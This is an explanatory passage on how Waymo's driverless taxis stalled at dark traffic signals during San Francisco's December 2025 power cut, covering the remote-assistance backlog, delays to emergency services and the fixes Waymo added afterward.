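Something similar happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the requests during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

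In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) said that lights began to fail at noon and that its cars had no notable problems for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers moved the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total doesn't measure the backlog alone.

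*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), puts the number of stalled taxis at over 1,500, but it seems to confuse stops with cars. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. The telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports 31 calls from the city's dispatchers and one wait of 53 minutes. The backup for remote assistance therefore became slow at the same time as remote assistance itself.

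The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a safe state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also notes that some of the taxis blocked one another, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A recovery set that is safe for one car can become unsafe when 20 cars need the same space. If the power cut had also taken down all wireless networks, no number of remote workers could have helped.

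Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. In the example with 100 vehicles, one message about the signals could replace hundreds of answers. But if that message is wrong, all 100 vehicles will act on it, so the company should check it more carefully than an answer to a single vehicle.
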